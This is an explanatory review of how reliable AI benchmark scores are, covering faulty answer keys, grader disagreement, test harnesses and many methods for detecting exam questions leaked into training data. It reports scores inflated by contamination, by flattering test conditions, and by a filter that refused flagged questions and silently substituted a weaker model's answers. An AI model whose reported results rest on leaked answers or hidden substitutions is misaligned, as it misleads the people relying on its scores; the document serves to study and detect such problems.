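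Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. Rankings can stay the same despite many errors in the answer key if each error lowers the strong models' scores by about the same amount. Such errors are a bigger problem for a claim of expert-level ability, because that claim depends on the score itself, not just the ranking.

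### Sampling error

Even with a perfect key, a score is uncertain because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 95% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/198) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times as large, or about 3 points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 92% to 98%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for scores close to 100%, gives 91% to 97%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

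When comparing two models on the same test, only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong matter. Suppose one model got seven questions right that the other missed, and missed three that the other got right, for a lead of four questions, or two percentage points. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so this lead is no reason to prefer one model to the other.

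Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the error caused by wrong answer keys. On the 2,158 text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the sampling margin for a score of 61.4% is only about two points. Correcting the exam moved scores by 7 to 10 points, several times that margin. Testers often publish the sampling margin but rarely the uncertainty from wrong keys.

### Grading

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. In Inspect's *GPQA*, a version of the exam for the UK government's open-source testing software, the model must reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter, which a program can read. When answers are free-form, the grader has to recognise when two different expressions mean the same thing, and testers usually give this job to another model. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used o3-mini, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI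 capabilities*. o3-mini is older and less capable than GPT-5, one of the models it graded.

Ballon and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by giving five models the 4,181 Omni-MATH problems suitable for exact grading. They graded every answer twice, once with Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's makers supplied, and once with GPT-5 mini. The two graders produced different rankings, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only under GPT-5 mini. For every model, the two scores differed most on the hardest problems, by up to 12 points.

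The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases, the benchmark had an error. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equivalent answers as different. For example, one answer key gives a sum of terms, while GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are always equal (both are 4 when n = 3), but Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong because only one involved rounding.

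Even a better grader can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers more. The key omits 9 and 2, for example, which qualify because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to treat the key as correct, marked GPT-5's complete answer wrong, while the weaker grader marked it right.

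### Prompts, tools and refusals

Developers usually choose the test conditions for the scores they announce, so they may choose flattering ones. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond by comparing announced scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025, so the results describe older models.

| Model | Announced score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
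|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is probably rare. However, the comparison was lenient because the standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions would produce. The developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so that choice should not have made their scores differ. Mistral did not publish a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six announced a higher score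 than Epoch AI measured. The average difference for the seven was 1.1 points, which is too small to affect a claim about expertise.

Larger gaps appeared on FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini, it gave each model two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter from Epoch AI suggested that the higher scores might have come from extra computation, tools or a vote among many answers, and doubted that the public could get scores that high from the model.

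Developers could prevent such doubts by describing their test conditions as fully as Epoch AI now does for FrontierMath. Epoch AI publishes the whole prompt, which includes permission to run Python code and a list of the available software libraries with their versions. A model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer, and the conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens. A missing answer scores zero. With this information, another tester can repeat the run and a reader can judge whether the limits were generous.

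Independent testers of Claude Fable 5 had a different problem in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Anthropic screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If the filter flagged a question, the tester got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read just the answers would have missed it.

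Claude Fable 5's score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests includes answers from Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused a question. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56% and the model fell from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. On *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long practical tasks, the filter affected about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over.

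Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the higher one includes answers from another model and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers. Scoring only the questions Fable 5 answered would not fix this. The filter removed questions from particular subjects, so the rest are not a fair sample of the exam. The higher score is still informative for someone deciding whether to use the product, provided they will get the same substitute model.

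Test conditions can matter as much when a model answers everything itself. ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules they have to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its tools and memory. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run, which used this second harness, also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

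OpenAI featured the 99.9% score in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the result owed more to the harness than to the model. The gap remained in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

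The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since it gives them all the same minimal interface. The adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game can remember earlier thoughts without writing them down. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% when it couldn't keep its reasoning and got a perfect score when it could. Its success therefore depends on that support, which a user's own software may not provide, but the lower score doesn't show that it lacks the reasoning ability for the rest of the test.

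### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers argued over whether a widely discussed failure was the fault of the models or of the test. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) summarise and criticise the experiment in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

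One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks it takes 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two groups of N checkers have to swap places, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the solver ferries pairs across a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together, and in Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle. The models had to write out every move without running code, and a simulator checked the moves.

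Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Even when given the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning had a basic limit.

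Khan and colleagues object that the models ran out of space. They estimate that each move takes about 8 tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 65,500. That is more than the typical limit of 64,000, so no model could have written a full solution however well it reasoned. The objection is sound for 13 or more disks, but by the same estimate 12 disks need only about 33,000 tokens, which leaves room for the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning that the models typically wrote. The limit is irrelevant to Checker Jumping, where even ten checkers on each side need only 120 moves.

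A further objection is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing m moves without a mistake is p^m. With p = 0.9999, the chance of finishing the 13-disk puzzle is 44%. With p = 0.999, it is about 1 in 3,600. A model that knows the procedure but occasionally slips would therefore show a steep fall in accuracy, so such a fall need not mean that reasoning breaks down at some size. Still, a person with a pencil can check for slips along the way, and these models evidently did not check well enough.

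Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, as Lawsen pointed out in a 2025 reply. Under the rules, a three-person boat can't get more than five pairs across, but the test included larger groups with the same size of boat. Any answer to these puzzles would have counted as a failure, including the correct answer, that the puzzle was impossible. GPT-5 lost its point on the perimeter question in the same way. The scores on the unsolvable puzzles provide no evidence and should be left out.

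Khan and colleagues also reran River Crossing with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o. Without tools, o4-mini failed every nontrivial puzzle, including the one with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared a solvable puzzle impossible. When they could write and run Python code, both models solved the puzzles with up to five pairs. With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o produced an invalid plan and did not detect the error. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it tested the plan in a simulation, found that it failed, and then found another that worked.

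This rerun covers only a few sessions, so it gives no reliable success rate. It does show that the failures of 2025 were not a limit on what a model could achieve with ordinary tools. But o4-mini's failure without tools supports Shojaee and colleagues, because the five-pair puzzle has a solution far too short to reach an output limit. The models of that time did have trouble carrying out a procedure in text alone. A fair repeat of the experiment would use only solvable puzzles whose answers fit the output limit, and would compare each model's results with the p^m curve. If accuracy fell faster than the curve, occasional slips could not fully explain the failures.

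## Detecting exam questions in the training data

GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond is a little higher than the exam's faulty questions should allow, possibly because the model had seen the official answers. GPQA and most of Humanity's Last Exam are public, so their questions can easily end up in the text that models learn from. Most developers keep that text secret, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it included the questions.

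### How questions leak

Exact copies are the simplest form of contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had filtered the data for copies and had reported the model's ZebraLogic score. They have since fixed the error.

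Training data can also contain the same task in different words. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's training data included another description of that task with a different program. Every MBPP exercise had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Some duplication is expected, because tasks like flattening a list are standard programming exercises. Duplicates of an expert exam's original questions should be rarer, and the harder CodeForces problems did have fewer.

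Translating a question changes its wording but keeps its meaning. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic versions of the MMLU test questions. All four then scored higher on the English originals.

Training a model on enough questions of one type can raise its score on test questions of that type that it has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Its accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but it scored close to chance there, so a small improvement might not have shown. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable, since the model did learn something, even if only about questions of this type.

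An AI agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the searches and page visits that Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research made on six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes three degrees of leakage, from mildest to worst: the search results include a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions, a page contains the question's text or source, or a page contains the answer too. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection, but to only three of 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

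This kind of leak is the easiest to prove, because the agent's log lists the pages it opened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used another model to check whether each page gave the answer away. On one of the six sets, the model detected 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and reported no false ones. On another, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real.

The effect on scores is less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leakage added up to 4 points on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no suspicious search results (20.8%). But three leaked answers can add only two points, so the rest must come from milder leaks or from differences in difficulty between the two groups. On MedQA, another of the six sets, the agent did better on the questions without suspicious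 search results.

### How much leakage adds to a score

Suppose that a share c of the items has leaked, that the model always gets those right, and that its true accuracy is a. Then

observed score = c + (1 − c)a

With c = 0.3 and a = 0.7, the observed score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, or 79%. The leak adds c(1 − a), which is nine percentage points here and would be smaller for a more accurate model.

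If 30% of the questions had leaked, solving the formula for a would give a true accuracy of 94.7% for the current record of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, and 44.9% for the current record of 61.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. About 80% of the GPQA Diamond questions would have to have leaked for the true accuracy to fall to the experts' 81.3%. That is possible, since Diamond has only 198 questions and a model that trained on the whole file would have seen them all.

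The assumption that the model answers every leaked item correctly is a worst case. Models forget much of their training data, and training on a question once may have little effect on how they answer it. The formula also doesn't account for Olmo 3's gains on unseen MuSR items.

### Experiments with planted questions

Researchers measure the effect of a leak by adding test questions to one model's training data and comparing that model with one trained without them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the models' accuracy, but at around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to the maximum.

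These models could not apply what they had learned to anything else. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero. The models were also poor at reproducing long solutions, and adding more randomness to their output cut the accuracy of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. But models this small can't do competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show how memory combines with real ability.

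Leaked questions can also have a delayed effect. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, mixed five copies of two test sets into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. Both groups were then trained further on clean questions of the same kind, and the contaminated models pulled ahead again, mostly by 2 to 4 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) included questions between 4 and 144 times and found that the effect grew with repetition and that later training could make a model forget the questions.

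The lead depended on the type of further training. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, it appeared only on the leaked tests. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries questions and receives a reward for correct answers, Kocyigit and Yildirim also found a smaller lead on related tests, which they take as a sign of real learning. However, one of the related tests consists of altered questions from GSM8K, one of the two leaked tests, so the learning may not have gone far beyond that benchmark.

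In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted half the questions from each of six benchmarks, including GPQA, in the fine-tuning data, along with worked answers from a stronger model.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Planted material | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | MATH test set, up to 3,162 copies | Almost none up to 10 copies, near the maximum from about 100 |
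| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 0.5 to 4 billion | Test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, five copies | About zero at first, mostly 2 to 4 points after further training |
| Abbas and colleagues | 1 to 7 billion | Arabic translation of the MMLU test set | 3 to 11 points |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 7 billion | Half of MuSR | About 20 points on both halves |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion, ordinary models | Half of six benchmarks, with worked answers | 7 to 9 points on average |
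| Wang, Li and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion, reasoning models | Half of six benchmarks, with worked answers | 3 to 12 points on average |

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a more realistic version of their experiment in which only 4 in every 10,000 training examples were reworded MuSR items. They estimate that duplicates occur naturally at this rate. Accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

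All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is hard to say what the results imply for larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but lost the advantage sooner when training continued on fresh text.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for exam questions. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses a typical rule. For each exam question, a program picks about 20 evenly spaced phrases of eight words and looks for them in every training conversation. The program deletes any conversation that contains at least half of a question's phrases.

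Searching for shared eight-word phrases catches copies, but changing one word in every eight defeats it because no eight-word phrase survives. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Filters can also raise false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that a reading test may quote Wikipedia, so finding the passage in the training data doesn't mean that the questions were there.

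A search by meaning finds more duplicates. One model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and another judges whether the closest pairs are duplicates. In a check against human labels, the judging model that Spiesberger and colleagues used recognised at least 96% of direct duplicates. It missed up to 30% of less direct ones and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs. The search took two days on eight high-end processors, although it covered only 1% of Olmo's pretraining text, plus all the data from later stages.

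### Tests that use the model's probabilities

Without the training data, a tester can check the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the exam questions, which tend to be higher for text it has trained on. The simplest test averages these probabilities over the whole question. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, because text the model hasn't trained on usually contains a few with very low probability. Another, the Zlib ratio, adjusts for how much a compression program can shrink the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't trained on it. All three tests need the model's token probabilities, which testers generally can't get for closed models.

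Researchers score these tests by how often they rank something the model has seen above something it hasn't, so guessing would score 50%. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the tests could tell seen datasets from unseen ones, using models with known training data. The plain average scored 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5% and the Zlib ratio 89.6%. The tests fail on translated questions. When Abbas and colleagues applied a newer version of Min-K% to the models they had trained on Arabic MMLU questions, it scored 33% to 44%, worse than guessing.

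Oren and colleagues devised a test with a known rate of false alarms. It relies on the order in which a benchmark's file lists the items. If the order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more probable than any other. The tester splits the items into groups and, for each group, calculates

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

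If the average of s over all groups is significantly above zero, the model has probably trained on the file. A tester who sets the significance threshold at 5% will wrongly flag about 5% of models that did not train on it.

Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, then tried this test on it. The test detected all seven sets planted at least ten times and none of the three planted once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies. They also checked several open models from 2023 and earlier, such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination. The one striking result, for Mistral on a science test, had a p-value of 0.001, but with about 40 comparisons, chance alone would produce a value that low at least once about 4% of the time. The finding is not evidence about current models. The test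 also misses paraphrases, translations and items that the model saw in a different order.

CoDeC, short for "Contamination Detection via Context", is the method that Zawalski and colleagues proposed. If someone shows a model a few items from an unfamiliar dataset, the next item usually becomes easier to predict, because the examples reveal the style and subject. If the model already knows the dataset, the examples add little and can even interfere with what it has memorised. For each item x, the tester calculates

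Δ(x) = log p(x after other items from the dataset) − log p(x alone)

where log p is the average over the item's tokens. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which the examples lowered the model's confidence:

CoDeC score = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / (total number of items)

In the comparison with the other three tests, CoDeC ranked seen datasets above unseen ones 99.9% of the time. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they resemble the training data or because their items are so varied that examples don't help. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. They also accept that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data, because training on similar material can produce the same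 result.

These scores count the items that became less probable, not the items that a model answered from memory. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026), an audit from October 2026, therefore reads too much into Qwen3-4B's 45.9% on MATH when it concludes that the model could solve much of the test by recall. That score is also within the range of unseen datasets. The comparison with Pythia-1.4B, an older model that scored 14.9%, is better evidence, though Qwen3 may have trained on more competition mathematics. Falcon3-3B's scores are more suspicious, at 70.8% on MATH and 78.1% on GSM8K.

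### Completing a cut-off question

A tester can also give the model the first part of a question and see whether it produces the rest. This needs only the model's output, and a long, exact continuation appears to prove that the question was in the training data. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, exactly when given the first 60% of the words.

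Anand measured how often the method goes wrong by testing seven open models on MATH-500 and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The February 2026 AIME problems are newer than all seven models, so a model that completes one has triggered a false alarm. When the models were given 40% or 60% of a problem, they never completed a recent AIME problem exactly. When they were given 80%, they completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the models had left to guess at 80%.

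Looser scoring adds false alarms. Some testers accept a continuation that shares most of its wording with the original, and by that standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 6.7% of the recent AIME problems when shown the first 60% of each. On MATH-500, it completed 31.5% of the problems with eight words or fewer remaining, but 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a problem and leaving at least 15 words to complete. Testers should also compare models from different developers. If they all complete a question, its ending is probably predictable. After correcting for this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still completed 11.4% of MATH-500, while the models from other families completed less than 2%.

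The method can also miss contamination. Two of the seven models were Qwen2.5-Math models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They completed almost no problems that other families couldn't, even though the larger one started from the model that had completed 54.6%. They may no longer be able to recite the questions but still benefit from having seen them, though Anand did not test this directly.

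### The Zero-CoT Probe

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) looks for memorised answers instead of memorised text. The idea is that a model with enough room for chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer, can solve leaked and new questions equally well, which hides the leak. If it has to answer at once, it will do better on questions whose answers it remembers. The probe has four steps.

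1. A model rewrites each question with new numbers of similar size and a new setting but the same logic. Two other models must agree that the new answer is correct.
2. The tester makes the model answer both versions without any reasoning. With an open model, the tester can begin the reply with "The final answer is". With a closed one, the tester has to rely on an instruction.
3. The tester compares the two sets of answers, either by accuracy or, where token probabilities are available, by how probable the model finds the correct answers.
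4. A significance test gives the p-value for the original questions' advantage, and a formula turns this into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1.

For p-values below about 0.37, the formula is

confidence = B/(B + 1), where B = 1/(−e × p × ln p)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.89. Each confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination if that probability was 50% before the test, so a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence.

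The probe did well on known cases. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on one part of MATH, and without reasoning it solved 49.3% of those problems and 31.3% of the altered ones. When Lan and colleagues reworded the originals but kept the numbers, it still solved 43.1%. On GSM1K, a school arithmetic test newer than the model, it solved 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the altered problems, and the confidence by accuracy stayed at 0.5. This suggests that the gap on MATH did not arise simply because altered numbers are harder to handle without written steps.

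There is little evidence for current commercial models. The probe flagged GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on both GSM8K and MATH-500. It found no significant difference for GPT-5.1, and Lan and colleagues don't know why the two models differ. Their way of altering questions works only on questions that contain numbers, which rules out the hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam. The probe also needs a fairly long exam. With 200 questions, about the length of GPQA Diamond, the accuracy version reached a confidence of only 0.89 for a model they had deliberately contaminated. Newer models may also not follow an instruction not to reason.

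### Reinforcement learning can hide a leak

Developers normally finish training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which can remove the evidence that many detectors need. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on exam questions, then ran ten detectors on it. The test that uses average probability ranked seen questions above unseen ones 75.5% of the time. The best detector, which also requires knowing what kind of data the model trained on, did so 89.1% of the time. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions lowered these figures to 61.3% and 80.1%. After more reinforcement learning, the tests based on probability alone were almost no better than guessing.

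The model still benefited from having seen the questions, scoring 7.1 points higher on average than a model that had received only clean fine-tuning, but the difference in probability between seen and unseen questions had disappeared. Wang, Li and colleagues traced this to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much any one attempt can change the model. When they removed clipping, the average-probability test lost only 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Additional fine-tuning on clean questions did not hide the leak either.

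Exam questions were even harder to detect when a finished reasoning model had been trained on them. Almost all the detectors performed close to chance, even on a model whose average score had risen by 12 points. Training on half of a benchmark had made the model more confident about the other half as well, so there was little difference in confidence to measure.

The Zero-CoT Probe performed better in a similar situation. Lan and colleagues, who invented the probe, fine-tuned two models on paraphrased questions and then applied reinforcement learning. The probe's confidence was close to 1 for the leaked questions and between 0.50 and 0.64 for those they had held back. This is encouraging, but the inventors ran the test themselves, and the models had no more than 8 billion parameters.

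### What a positive or negative result means

The tests differ in how much a positive result proves. Finding a copy of the exam questions in the training data proves that they leaked, and a very low p-value in the item-order test comes close to proof. A long, exact completion that models from other developers can't produce is also strong evidence. A high CoDeC score shows only that the model has learned this dataset or very similar data.

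Proof of a leak doesn't show that the score is too high. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on the GSM8K questions that Lan and colleagues used, and the probe detected this clearly. But when the model could reason, it solved 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the altered versions, so the leak had not raised its score. After a positive result, the score can't count as evidence of performance on new questions until someone has measured the difference between the model's results on original and altered questions.

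A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 60% of contaminated benchmarks and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If a tester initially thinks contamination is as likely as not, a positive result raises the probability to 92%, but a negative one lowers it only to 30%. If reinforcement learning has reduced the detector to guessing, a negative result doesn't change the probability at all. If a developer reports that it filtered its data for overlapping text, exact copies are probably rare, but paraphrases and translations may remain. Nobody outside the company can rule them out for a closed model. Only questions written after the training data's cutoff date are certain not to have been in it.

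## Testing on questions written after training

A tester who can't rule out a leak can still measure how much it adds to a score. The model takes two tests of the same difficulty, an old one that it may have seen and a new one that it can't have seen, because the questions are private or newer than its training data. The gap between the scores has three parts:

old score − new score = effect of the leak + difference in difficulty + chance

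Using a large number of questions keeps the random error small. Differences in difficulty are harder to control, because the tester has to know that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The method needs only the model's answers and, unlike statistical detectors, shows how inflated a score is.

### GSM1K

The best-known example of a matched test is GSM1K, a set of 1,205 new school arithmetic problems that the company Scale AI wrote to imitate GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the set was built. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from AI. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers. The team threw out every problem where the two answers differed, about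 a third of the 2,108 drafts. It also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models of the time did worse with large numbers.

Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways how well the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data that predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but models that old solve so few of these problems that the comparison is weak evidence.

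The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1K. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models scored lower. At 90% accuracy on two tests of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 2.4 points, so the largest drops are real. A drop doesn't mean that a model had only memorised answers, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

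Scores barely fell for the strongest models of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. These models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A leak also can't raise a strong model's score by much. If a model solves 95% of new problems, a leak can add at most five points. A small gap therefore shows that the score is about right, but some problems may still have leaked.

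### Dated contests

Mathematics contests produce new problems every year, and the human contestants' results can be used to adjust for differences in difficulty. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and Sofia University, tests models on each contest soon after it takes place. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. They assumed that a model with no unfair advantage would match the same percentile of human contestants in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 edition, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

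AIME has only 30 questions a year. For a single model with 80% accuracy, chance could produce a gap of up to 20 points, so most of these gaps would be weak evidence of a leak on their own. The stronger evidence is that so many models had gaps in the same direction, and that the gap was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

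GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and 88.3% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, while the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. However, GPT-5 came out several months after both contests, and MathArena marks such results as possibly contaminated. A strict test would use only models released before the contest. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems appeared, so testers can leave out any old enough to be in a given model's training data.

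Questions written after a model was trained can still resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 in AIME 2025, mostly the easier ones. The more closely a new test resembles an old one, the better it matches in difficulty, but the less it can show whether a model has learned to handle only that type of question. For example, a test made from the unseen half of MuSR would not have exposed Olmo 3's training on the other half.

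By 2026, most contests were too easy to be useful tests of the leading models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) explains that MathArena has retired its contest sets and now takes questions from new research papers. For ArXivMath, its monthly set of questions with a short exact answer, an AI model screens the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them. For each remaining paper, it reads the full text, writes a question that the paper is the first to answer, and checks that the question is complete and doesn't give the answer away. A person then reviews the result. One edition takes about $100 and a day of the reviewer's time, far less than an expert-written exam such as GPQA. The models being tested can run code but can't use the internet, because the answers are in public papers.

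The top model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 96.5% on the August 2026 questions, 91.5% on those from September and 90.4% on those from October. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 86.0% to 79.8% over the same months, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 64.9% to 45.7%. Gemini 4 Argon's score hardly changed. Nobody has matched the questions for difficulty across months, so these drops are weak evidence of a leak.

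Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on questions from before and after their release, which they take as a sign that contamination is limited. But each month has only about 50 questions. For a model with 85% accuracy, two sets of that size could differ by 14 points by chance, so the comparison can rule out only heavy contamination.

### Private tests

The other way to keep questions new is to keep them secret. Scale AI withheld GSM1K but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing a closed model still means sending its developer the questions. Zhang and colleagues thought developers didn't usually train on such data, but kept some unused problems in reserve in case they were wrong.

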